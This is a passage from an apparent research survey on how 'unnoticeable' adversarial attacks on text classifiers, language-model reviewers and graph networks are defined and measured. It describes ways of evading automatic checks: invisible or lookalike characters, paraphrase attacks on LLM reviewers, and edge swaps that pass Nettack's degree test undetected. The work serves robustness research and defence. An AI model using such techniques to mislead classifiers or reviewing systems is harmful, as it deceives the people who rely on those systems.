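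Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version, TFAdjusted, with the same search procedure. They added LanguageTool and used human ratings to set the similarity thresholds. They set the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute at 0.9, based on ratings of word pairs. For sentence similarity, they generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where judges agreed on average that the examples preserved the original meaning. This threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's sentence threshold because they also switched sentence encoders.

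| Dataset | Meaning preserved, TextFooler | Meaning preserved, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

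(In SNLI and MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.)

Judges identified the origin of 58.8% of sentences when the altered ones came from TFAdjusted, closer to chance but still above it. The word threshold accounted for most of the fall in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, success rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker raised success by less than two percentage points.

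The low success rates apply to synonym swaps within these constraints. Morris and colleagues left open how robust BERT is to paraphrases that rigorously preserve meaning.

### A success rate depends on its constraints

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. TextFooler accepted substitutes with a word similarity as low as 0.5, whereas GeneticAttack required at least 0.75, so the higher rate was not necessarily due to a better search procedure. (Jin and colleagues give their minimum as 0.7, but both teams that later re-ran TextFooler list it as 0.5.) Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search procedures under the same constraints, on film-review sentences.

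| Search procedure | Success under TextFooler's constraints | Success under TFAdjusted's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search was slightly better in both cases, though it needed over 40 times as many queries to the model. Switching the constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for switching the search. Readers can therefore learn little about an attack or a model from a success rate reported without its constraints.

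An attack's stated similarity threshold may not limit how much the text changes overall. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so every step can meet the threshold even if the final text is very different from the original. When they kept the same threshold but always compared with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News, a set of short news articles, and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. The results that Jin and colleagues published fit this explanation. AG News articles altered to mislead BERT had an average final similarity to the original of 0.57, below the required minimum of 0.878 that Hauser and colleagues reported.

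### Where the automatic scores fail

Raising a threshold helps only if good substitutes score higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee (2022) tested this on AG News in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* They sorted possible substitutes with WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by sense. For instance, in "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits, while "urge" is a synonym for another sense of "recommend".

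They then measured how well word similarity separates synonyms of the right sense from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.98 for antonyms, as expected from embeddings designed to push antonyms apart, but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it was 0.43, which is worse than chance, so a higher threshold favours words in the wrong grammatical form over real synonyms.

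Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per article and compared sentence embeddings of the original and changed text. Similarity fell about as much with antonyms as with synonyms. When they used random common words instead, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives similar embeddings to any two passages that share most of their words.

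LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms in a test by Chiang and Lee. They took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's examples contained no new grammatical errors according to LanguageTool, but the same program had been used to filter them. Chiang and Lee found that these examples often consisted of wrong verb forms. The high word threshold makes such substitutions more likely, and LanguageTool overlooks them. An attack that searches for texts that pass an automatic check is likely to find texts on which the check is wrong.

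Changing more words also makes an attack less likely to preserve meaning. Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate single substitutions from four attacks. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions, shown in context, scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. If an attack is valid only when every substitution is, and the substitutions are independent, about 6% of attacks with two changes are valid and about 1% of those with three. They applied this calculation to the number of words each attack changed and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning. They argue that assuming independence, though a simplification, overstates how many attacks preserve meaning.

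However, TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15% may be too low. Hauser and colleagues also found that people accepted some substitutions well below the 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds, so TFAdjusted must reject some valid attacks. Xu and colleagues judged TextFooler the best of six attacks overall, and in one test people rated the reviews it altered as slightly more natural than unaltered ones.

### Text that looks identical

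Two different texts can look exactly the same to a reader. A computer stores text as a sequence of numerical codes, which a font turns into visible shapes called glyphs, and different codes can produce the same picture. For example, the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look alike in most fonts, and some formatting characters have no visible shape.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, call a change to the encoding imperceptible in either of two cases. In the stricter case, software that follows the Unicode text standard displays both strings identically. If r(x) is the picture that a given program and font produce from the string x, then

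x′ ≠ x but r(x′) = r(x)

The looser case covers visible differences that the average reader would not notice in common fonts. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the human reader could be replaced by a limit on how much any pixel of the rendered text changes, which is an L-infinity bound.

Under the strict definition, a reader can't detect the change even with both versions side by side, so any label that depends only on what the reader sees stays the same. A program that compares the character codes does detect it. Morris and colleagues' observation therefore holds for software but not, in this case, for human readers.

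What counts as unnoticeable also depends on the software that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, and according to the paper, other software may display some of these.

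Lookalike letters raise a similar problem. The Unicode Consortium separately lists characters that fonts are meant to draw with the same glyph and characters that people tend to confuse. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) uses only characters meant to look the same, because other resemblances vary with the font and are partly subjective. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) also allows letters that are only similar, and reports that the changes affect people mildly or not at all. This is evidence that the changes preserve the label, since people can still read the text, but they may well notice the odd letters.

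The strict definition suggests a defence: convert all strings that look the same into one standard string before the model receives them, so that the model must treat them identically. Boucher and colleagues tested a general version, which turns each text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. On an English-to-French translation system, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. Errors in reading the images reduced the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%.

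Simpler measures include removing invisible characters, replacing lookalikes with their most common counterparts and rearranging the codes to match their order on screen. But some applications need the invisible characters, and compiling a full table of lookalikes would take a lot of work because Unicode already contained more than 143,000 characters in 2021.

### Constraints on paraphrases by language models

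The tests of TextFooler date from 2019 to 2022 and concern programs that swap words one at a time to mislead the classifiers of the time. Attackers can now have a language model rewrite a whole passage. Word-by-word similarity is of little use there, because the words in the rewrite no longer correspond one to one with those in the original. The constraints in papers from 2025 and 2026 still largely fall into the same categories.

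Many proposed constraints still rely on a similarity threshold. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) requires the similarity between the original and altered text to meet a preset value. Its attack checks the score while generating the text, choosing closer words when similarity is below the threshold and more distant ones when it is above. The finished text therefore tends to lie near the threshold, where an error in the score is most likely to change whether the text meets it.

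*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) paraphrases exam questions but leaves the answer options unchanged. It filters the paraphrases with constraints on semantic and grammatical similarity from TextAttack, a software library by Morris and colleagues. It also adds a "constraint" that one chosen model must answer wrongly while other models answer correctly. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, this condition is part of the goal because it concerns the models' answers, not how the question may change.

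*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and reports two measures of how much each attack changes the text. The modification rate is the number of changed characters divided by the average length of the original and altered sentences, so it can exceed 100%. BERTScore compares the two texts using BERT's embeddings. Word-swapping attacks, including TextFooler, changed about 7% to 14% of the characters and had a BERTScore above 0.98. An attack that rewrites the style of whole sentences changed over 130% and scored 0.86. These figures don't establish that the word swaps preserved meaning better, because a change of style can leave the content intact, and Chiang and Lee's results suggest that embedding scores partly reflect how many words two texts share.

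Other papers use a language model to judge whether two texts have similar meanings. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a model rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 10. According to the paper, raising the minimum rating keeps the text closer to the original but makes attacks less successful. *SPARTA* (2025) combines such ratings with a cosine threshold, partly because it is still unclear how reliable language models are as judges.

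Some researchers still ask people to judge whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning. For *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), three doctoral students compared original abstracts of scientific papers with rewritten ones, scoring the meaning 0 if it was completely different, 1 if partly different and 2 if the same. Abstracts rewritten by PAIR, an earlier attack in which a language model repeatedly refines its own attempts, averaged below 1, even though the students found their language moderately natural.

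## Do people notice altered text?

Experimenters can ask readers two questions about an altered text. Asking what label it deserves tests whether the change preserved the label, and asking whether anyone has tampered with it tests whether readers can detect the change. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) put both questions to 378 people in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They call the first property validity and the second naturalness. Most researchers whose attacks they reviewed had used no more than six judges, if any, and had usually tested only their own method.

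### A survey of 378 readers

The survey covered nine attacks that replace words. Three (BAE, BERTAttack and CLARE) take their substitutes from a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanked-out words. Three (FGA, IGA and PSO) evolve a text through many small variations. The other three (Kuleshov, PWWS and TextFooler) change one word after another, keeping whatever works best at each step. The attacks targeted sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained on IMDB film reviews, sentences from film reviews and Yelp business reviews. No text in the survey was longer than 50 words.

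Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts in random order, never two versions of the same one. They labelled each text positive or negative, said whether it was grammatical, rated how clear its meaning was from 1 to 4, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the suspicious words. In later rounds, participants saw four more altered texts, first with the number of changed words and then next to the originals.

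Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the same label as the dataset, compared with 88.78% of the originals. They suspected 60.33% of the altered texts of being computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, but some of these answers must be ordinary mistakes, since readers also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. If they misread altered texts equally often, the attacks changed the perceived sentiment of about 22% of texts:

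(0.8878 − 0.7186) / (0.8878 − 0.1122) ≈ 0.22

The averages hide large differences between the attacks.

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
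| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | not applicable |

BAE and CLARE were among the three least suspected attacks, yet readers labelled their texts only slightly more accurately than chance. Both attacks take words from a masked language model, which can suggest the opposite of the original word. Kuleshov's attack hardly affected readers' labels, but they suspected nearly two thirds of its texts. How often readers suspect an attack's texts is therefore a poor guide to how accurately they label them.

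Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changed words and considered them less clear, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changes and correct labelling. This may be because an attack that succeeds with a single substitution has often replaced the word that carried the opinion. A tighter limit on changed words would thus make these attacks harder to spot without making them more likely to preserve the label.

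The overall suspicion rate also depends on how heavily the sampled texts were altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed. More than three quarters of the TextFooler texts that people judged in isolation had over 20% of their words changed, whereas Jin and colleagues reported an average of 16.7% for the same attack on film-review sentences. Readers would probably suspect fewer texts in a sample that matched the attacks' usual output. Dyrmishi and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing the even spread of alteration levels among their limitations.

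### What made readers suspicious

Unclear meaning was the best predictor of suspicion. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose clarity they rated 1, 75.7% of those they rated 2, 56.7% of those they rated 3, and 25.5% of those they rated 4, which is close to the 21.43% of original texts they suspected. However, the same person rated a text's clarity and judged whether it had been altered, so suspecting a text may have led them to rate it as less clear.

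According to the paper, grammar had little effect on readers' suspicions, and readers even reported errors more often in texts they took for originals (73.0%) than in texts they thought altered (44.6%). The underlying table can also be read differently. Readers were asked whether each text *respects* grammar rules, and the table gives the share of altered texts they suspected for each answer. If "no" means that the text does not respect the rules, readers suspected 73.0% of the altered texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct.

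This interpretation would also explain two odd results. Readers reported the most errors in CLARE's texts when they saw them alone but the fewest when they compared them with the originals, and the reverse for BERTAttack. Readers also appeared to report fewer errors in more heavily altered texts, although the LanguageTool grammar checker found more in them. Grammar may therefore matter more than the paper concludes. LanguageTool missed much of what people noticed, finding errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%.

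Participants could often identify which words had been changed. In texts they suspected, they marked 45.28% of the altered words. When they knew how many words to pick, they found 52.38%. Picking at random would have found roughly a quarter, since about a quarter of the words had been changed on average.

Readers' command of English made little difference to how they labelled the texts. Readers with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native or bilingual speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. But these figures don't include how often each group suspected original texts, so the professional group's higher rate may only reflect greater suspicion of all texts.

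### Suspicion rates and base rates

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a reader's ability to tell two kinds of text apart from their readiness to call a text altered. Its usual measure is

d′ = z(share of altered texts suspected) − z(share of originals suspected)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve below which a share p of the curve lies. With the survey's overall rates, this gives

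d′ = z(0.6033) − z(0.2143) ≈ 0.26 − (−0.79) = 1.05

A d′ of 0 means readers cannot tell altered texts from original ones. A d′ of 1.05 corresponds to about 70% correct answers when half the texts are altered. The rates Morris and colleagues found for film-review sentences also give a d′ of about 1.05. Among the nine attacks, d′ ranges from about 0.7 for FGA to 1.3 for PSO. These figures are only illustrative because they pool many readers and texts, and assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for altered and original texts.

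How much a reader's suspicion reveals also depends on how common altered texts are. In the first part of the survey, half the texts were altered, so a suspected text really was altered about 74% of the time. Now suppose that only one text in a hundred is altered, and that people suspect each kind of text at the same rates as before. Out of 10,000 texts, they would suspect about 60 of the 100 altered ones, but also about 2,122 of the 9,900 originals. The chance that a suspected text is altered would be

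60 / (60 + 2,122) ≈ 2.8%

Stricter judgment would not solve the problem. If readers kept the same d′ but suspected only 1% of originals, they would catch only about a tenth of the altered texts, and about 9% of the texts they suspected would be altered. In practice, people who expected few altered texts would probably suspect fewer of both kinds. A change that is easy to notice in an experiment can therefore be hard to act on in an inbox, where altered texts are rare. A definition of "undetectable" should also specify how often the reader meets altered texts, in addition to the text and the reader. These figures don't show whether human suspicion matters to the attacker.

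### Longer texts and human attackers

Participants in the survey knew that some texts had been altered, and an attacker has few places to hide a change in a short review. Attacks did better on longer texts. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, replaced about 3% of the words in IMDB reviews, which averaged 258 words. People labelled 92% of the originals and 90% of the altered reviews correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the likelihood that a machine had replaced some words at 2.59 for originals and 3.14 for altered reviews. For news articles averaging 43 words, the attack had to replace about 15% of the words. People labelled 90% of the originals and 81% of the altered articles correctly, and the likelihood rating rose from 2.18 to 3.16.

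The same experiment showed a weakness of side-by-side comparisons. When both texts were the same original, people should have rated their similarity 5. The ratings averaged 4.96 for the news articles but only 4.13 for the longer film reviews. Similarity ratings for long texts therefore partly measure the reader's attention.

Some attacks succeed by changing the opinion a text expresses. Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge TextFooler and two other attacks, using 50 examples for each attack at each of two strengths. Workers could label the sentiment as positive, negative or impossible to tell. For all three attacks, the altered texts conveyed the original sentiment less well than the unaltered texts did, and Xu and colleagues say that such methods in a way "cheat" by reversing the opinion. They saw this most clearly in short Yelp reviews that expressed a strong view. The workers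 also rated TextFooler's texts as highly natural, which does not necessarily conflict with the suspicion TextFooler aroused in the later survey. In the earlier study, TextFooler could change at most seven words, and workers rated only how natural a text read. A text can read naturally even to someone who, if asked, would guess that a program had altered it.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people are better than algorithms at finding harmless substitutions. They asked 43 crowd workers to mislead a sentiment classifier on 170 IMDB reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any. They saw the model's response after each attempt, and the interface highlighted the words that mattered most to its prediction.

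The workers misled the model on 48.8% of the reviews, but independent judges found that only 58% of those altered reviews still had the original sentiment. Under a third of all attempts therefore misled the model and kept the sentiment. Of the attempts that failed to mislead the model, 90% kept the sentiment. In an earlier practice task, where workers could ignore meaning and grammar, their success rate was 86%. Evidently, even people who understand a text and have been told to preserve its meaning often mislead a model by changing that meaning.

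The algorithms preserved sentiment better, in 82% to 93% of their successful texts. The later survey of short texts includes comparable figures for four of the algorithms.

| Attack | Short texts, Dyrmishi and colleagues | IMDB reviews, Mozes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 82% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 86% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% |

The attacks targeted different models, and Mozes and colleagues averaged several judges' ratings for each text, which evens out individual mistakes. But the length of the reviews probably accounts for part of the difference. In one example, a reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and PSO replaced it with "deepest". Either word turns the phrase into praise, but readers still gave the whole review the most negative rating possible because the other sentences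 conveyed the original opinion.

The human attackers' one clear advantage was that they needed fewer attempts to mislead the model. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, they needed an average of 10.9 attempts, while TextFooler needed 515 queries and PSO more than 140,000. In most comparisons, readers found the human-made and machine-made texts about equally natural.

All of these attacks replace words. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead inserts phrases, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". People labelled 84.5% of the expanded IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 88.0% of the originals, and rated them almost as natural (2.65 against 2.69 out of 3). In a second task, people judged whether two questions ask the same thing. They were right about 85.0% of the original pairs, 80.0% of the expanded ones and 71.5% of those altered by TextFooler, although the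 expanded questions had slightly worse grammar than TextFooler's. The labels survived because the attack followed the logic of the task, not because the changes were small. When two questions had the same meaning, AdvExpander added the same phrase to both, so the pair normally still matched.

### Rewrites by language models

The word-replacement studies used attacks and classifiers from 2021 or earlier, all on English text. A fluent rewrite by a current language model would avoid many of the clumsy substitutions that readers noticed. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, a 2026 thesis, reports that 105 people recognised paraphrases by GPT-3, a model from 2020, with a mean accuracy of 53%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that, across 2,318 judgements, people could not distinguish news written entirely by models from six families from news written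 by humans.

These two results suggest that a fluent rewrite would not look machine-made to someone who has never seen the original. But neither concerns attacks on a classifier, and they leave open whether an attacker's rewrite keeps the correct label. Two studies of lie detection come closer to this question. The first, *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), used GPT-4o to rewrite invented autobiographical stories so that they would seem true, either to people or to a classifier. The people who invented the stories had worked from short summaries of real events. A separate group of 244 people rated how realistically each story followed from its summary, from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.89 and the two kinds of rewrite averaged 3.83 and 3.85, a difference small enough to be chance.

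*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared human attackers with the language model Llama 3.3. Both had up to ten attempts to reverse a classifier's verdict on whether a story was true or invented, and both were told to preserve the story's meaning. In the same kind of summary test, 349 raters found that the human rewrites followed less realistically from the summaries than the originals did, while the model's rewrites did not. The researchers therefore excluded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, almost a quarter of those still in the study, and none of the model's. Llama changed most of the measured linguistic features more than people did, yet raters judged its rewrites more faithful.

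The summary test is lenient, however. A summary of two or three sentences omits most of a story's details, so a rewrite can lose or invent many of them and still match the summary. In one example, the original describes breakfast with a niece. The human attacker kept the time of day and the decision to forget about dieting, but Llama dropped both and added a line about "lasting memories". The correct label in these studies also depends on whether the event happened, which no reader can determine from the text.

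The raters in the two lie-detection studies never had to say whether a program had altered the story. In the study by Pfründer and colleagues, simple classifiers distinguished the originals from the rewrites with about 80% accuracy, using 30 features such as sentence complexity and the proportion of verbs. A machine can therefore detect a rewrite even when it seems faithful to human raters.

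## Which properties of a graph is an unnoticeable change supposed to preserve?

Researchers can show readers an altered sentence and ask what they notice, but this does not work for a large graph. A drawing of Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers and 7,981 citations, has too many lines for anyone to notice that five had moved. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* that whether two graphs "look similar" is vague and subjective. As with text, changes to a graph are discrete, and the smallest is adding or removing one edge.

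Zügner and colleagues proposed the first answer in 2018 with an attack called Nettack. It limits the number of changes and allows only those that preserve certain statistical properties of the graph. Later papers used the same approach with other properties. Preserving a property can matter because an observer might check it or because the correct labels might depend on it.

### How Nettack tests the edges

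Nettack tries to change the predicted class of one target node by editing the target or a few of its neighbours. At each step it lists the edits that pass its tests and makes the one that most favours a wrong class in a simplified copy of the classifier. It stops when it reaches its limit on edits, which in the main experiments was the target's number of edges plus two.

The first test concerns the distribution of node degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges. Zügner and colleagues consider this distribution the most prominent characteristic of a graph's structure. In many networks, most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. Such a distribution often resembles a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α). The test checks whether the original and altered graphs could share the same exponent α.

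1. Ignore all nodes with fewer than d_min edges. Let n be the number of nodes that remain and S the sum of the natural logarithms of their degrees. The exponent is then approximately α ≈ 1 + n / (S − n ln(d_min − ½)). Calculate it for the original graph G, the altered graph G′ and the two lists of degrees combined.
2. For each of the three, calculate the log-likelihood l, which measures how well the fitted power law accounts for the degrees: l = n ln(α − 1) + n(α − 1) ln d_min − αS.
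3. Compare one shared power law with two separate ones: Λ = −2 l(combined) + 2 [l(G) + l(G′)].

A large Λ means that two separate power laws fit much better than one, which suggests that someone has changed the degrees.

The formula in step 2 differs from the one that Zügner and colleagues print, which is n ln α + nα ln d_min + (α + 1)S. They took it from Bessi (2015), in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, who starts from this likelihood:

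αⁿ · d_minⁿᵅ · ∏ 1/dᵢ^(α+1)

The degrees dᵢ are in the denominator, so the last term of the logarithm must be −(α + 1)S, but both papers print a plus sign. With the plus sign, the formula is not a log-likelihood, and the usual statistical threshold for Λ no longer applies. The degrees in this product also have the exponent α + 1, whereas the α from step 1 is already the whole exponent, so α must be replaced by α − 1 in the product.

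The estimate in step 1 is an approximation that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman derived for large minimum values in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). Many papers in a citation network have only two or three neighbours, so a low d_min makes the approximation rough, while a high one excludes most of the graph from the test.

### A deliberately strict threshold

If two large samples come from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A conventional test flags a difference when Λ exceeds 3.84, which limits false alarms, or type I errors, to 5% of such cases.

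Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would worry more about type II errors, in which the test misses a real manipulation. They could not calculate the type II error rate, but lowering the threshold generally reduces it at the cost of more false alarms. They therefore chose a threshold so low that even two honest samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. Nettack may make a change only if

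Λ(G, G′) < 0.004

This is less strict than it sounds, because the 95% applies to two samples drawn independently. An altered graph is a copy of the original with a few edits, so Λ starts at 0. The threshold does restrict a one-sided attack. In a network with 2,000 nodes above the minimum degree and an exponent of 2.5, adding roughly three or four edges between nodes of degree 3 would reach the limit. But if the attacker also deletes an equal number of edges between nodes of degree 4, Λ returns to 0.

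The test also reduces the list of degrees to two numbers, n and S. If two nodes with degrees 2 and 8 both end up with degree 4, S stays the same, because 2 × 8 = 4 × 4. Λ is again 0, although the degrees have changed.

### Rewiring a graph without changing any degree

Take two edges, a–b and c–d, and replace them with a–d and c–b. Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so every degree in the graph stays the same. The altered graph therefore has the same n and S as the original, and the same exponent α. For the combined list, both numbers double:

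α(combined) ≈ 1 + 2n / (2S − 2n ln(d_min − ½)) = α

With the same α, every term of the log-likelihood is proportional to n or S, so l(combined) = 2l, where l is the value for either graph alone. Then

Λ = −2 · 2l + 2 (l + l) = 0

The result is exactly 0 whichever sign the last term of l has, and it remains 0 however often the attacker repeats the swap, so even the strictest threshold can't detect these swaps. A known result in graph theory is that a series of such swaps can turn a graph into any other graph in which every node has the same degree as before.

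In a graph of six papers, papers 1, 2 and 3 are about physics and papers 4, 5 and 6 are about linguistics. Each paper is linked to the other two on its subject. Replacing the edges 1–2 and 4–5 with 1–4 and 2–5 turns the two triangles into a single ring. Further swaps can produce the ring 1–4–2–5–3–6, in which every citation joins a physics paper to a linguistics paper. Λ doesn't change, because all six papers have degree 2 throughout.

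Nettack's budget still limits how many swaps an attacker can make, since each swap uses four changes, but the degree test doesn't restrict swaps any further. The budget is the target's degree plus two, so an attacker can remove all of a paper's citations and add two new ones.

The argument for preserving the degree distribution is that observers can easily tell very different distributions apart. This supports treating a large shift as noticeable, but a graph with the same degrees may still look altered to someone who checks other properties. The degree distribution has even less to do with the correct labels, because in a citation network, a paper's topic hardly depends on how many papers have three citations.

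### Which words may an attacker add?

Nettack can also edit a node's features, which in Cora-ML record the words in a paper's abstract. Zügner and colleagues' second test therefore uses pairs of words, not just how often each word occurs in the whole dataset. Those totals would barely change if an edit put two words that had never appeared together into the same abstract.

They build a graph of words, with an edge between any two that occur together in at least one paper. Let Sᵤ be the set of words originally in paper u, and dⱼ the number of other words with which word j has occurred. A random walker starts at a random word in Sᵤ and takes one step along a random edge. The probability of arriving at a new word i is

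p(i | Sᵤ) = (1/|Sᵤ|) · Σ Eᵢⱼ / dⱼ, summed over all words j in Sᵤ

where Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise. Nettack may add word i if this probability exceeds half its maximum, which is the value for a word that has occurred with every word in the paper. Removing a word is always allowed because it creates no new pairs.

Suppose an abstract contains only "entropy", which has occurred with 2 other words, and "method", which has occurred with 10. The maximum score is ½ × (1/2 + 1/10) = 0.30, so a new word must score more than half of that, 0.15. A word that has occurred with "entropy" but not "method" scores ½ × 1/2 = 0.25 and passes, while one that has occurred with "method" but not "entropy" scores ½ × 1/10 = 0.05 and fails. Occurring with a common word adds little to a word's score, which is sensible because common words occur with almost everything.

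The test checks each new word against the original abstract, but not against other new words. An attacker can therefore add two words that have never occurred together, as long as each fits the original text, even though the test was meant to prevent such pairs.

Without the test, Nettack often added words that were rare in the paper's class, such as "david" for papers on neural networks. With it, the most frequent additions to these papers included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Zügner and colleagues consider these words more subtle, which is probably right, because each already occurred in at least 25 papers of the class. But the words are also typical of probabilistic models, another class in the dataset. An abstract that gains several of them may look natural and also be partly about a different topic. The test makes additions harder to notice, but it can lead the attacker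 to choose words that bear on which label is correct.

Under both constraints, Nettack reduced a retrained graph convolutional network's accuracy on the selected target papers in Cora-ML from 90% to 1%. When Nettack could edit only five neighbours of the target, accuracy fell to 67%. Zügner and colleagues conclude that the constraints make the changes more realistic without hindering the attack. They did not test whether people notice the changes.

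### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on degrees and clustering

Later work replaced the power-law fit with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which does not assume any particular shape. For each value x, it compares the share of nodes at or below x in the two graphs, and takes the largest gap:

D = max over x of |F_G(x) − F_G′(x)|

*Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) applied it to degree and the local clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. Every node has a coefficient of 1 in a triangle and 0 in a ring of six, so this statistic does detect the swap that joined the two triangles.

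Hussain and colleagues chose these properties because their own attack, Structack, changes them. It uses only the graph's edges, and links pairs of poorly connected nodes that lie far apart. This raises many low degrees and gives nodes neighbours that are not linked to each other. Hussain and colleagues call an attack unnoticeable if neither test finds a significant difference at the 5% level. They then looked for the largest share of edges that each attack could change while remaining unnoticeable.

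| Attack | Citeseer (3,668 edges) | Cora (5,069 edges) | PubMed (44,325 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new edges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| PGD, which uses the model's gradients | 10% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Structack, by PageRank and Katz similarity | 1% | 0.75% | 0.3% |

By this definition, PGD could change about 380 edges in Cora unnoticed. It had already reduced a graph network's accuracy from 83.4% to 75.2% after changing 5% of the edges.

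Much of the difference between the columns comes from the size of the graphs. For two samples of n nodes each, the 5% threshold for D is about 1.36 × √(2/n). In this version of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes, the threshold is 0.039, so up to about 95 papers can move from one side of any given degree to the other before D exceeds it. In PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, the threshold is 0.014. The same proportional change may therefore count as unnoticeable in a small graph but noticeable in a large one, even though it is no easier to see in the large one.

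Hussain and colleagues also require strong evidence of a statistical difference before rejecting a change, whereas Nettack rejects a change on the slightest difference. But a non-significant result doesn't establish that two distributions are the same. The 5% significance level is also only approximate here because, as Bessi notes, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes continuous data and many nodes share the same degree.

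Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two properties and that real networks grow, so some change is normal even without an attack. (Such tests also require a copy of the original graph, and researchers dispute whether a defender would have one.)

A more basic limit of such statistics is that they depend only on the edges. If an attacker swaps the texts of a physics paper and a linguistics paper but leaves all citations in place, every degree and clustering coefficient stays the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) make this objection to the degree test in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. They note that shuffling the features among the nodes can produce many graphs with the same degrees but completely different meanings.

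### Preserving the similarity of neighbours

Chen, Yang and colleagues instead proposed preserving homophily, which depends on the edges and the features together. They define the homophily of a node u by comparing its features Xᵤ with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

hᵤ = sim(rᵤ, Xᵤ), where rᵤ = Σ Xⱼ / √(dⱼdᵤ), summed over all neighbours j of u

Here sim is usually cosine similarity, and the weights are those that a graph convolutional network uses. An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if

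m(H_G, H_G′) ≤ Δ_H

where H_G is the distribution of hᵤ over all nodes, m is a measure of distance between distributions and Δ_H is the largest shift allowed.

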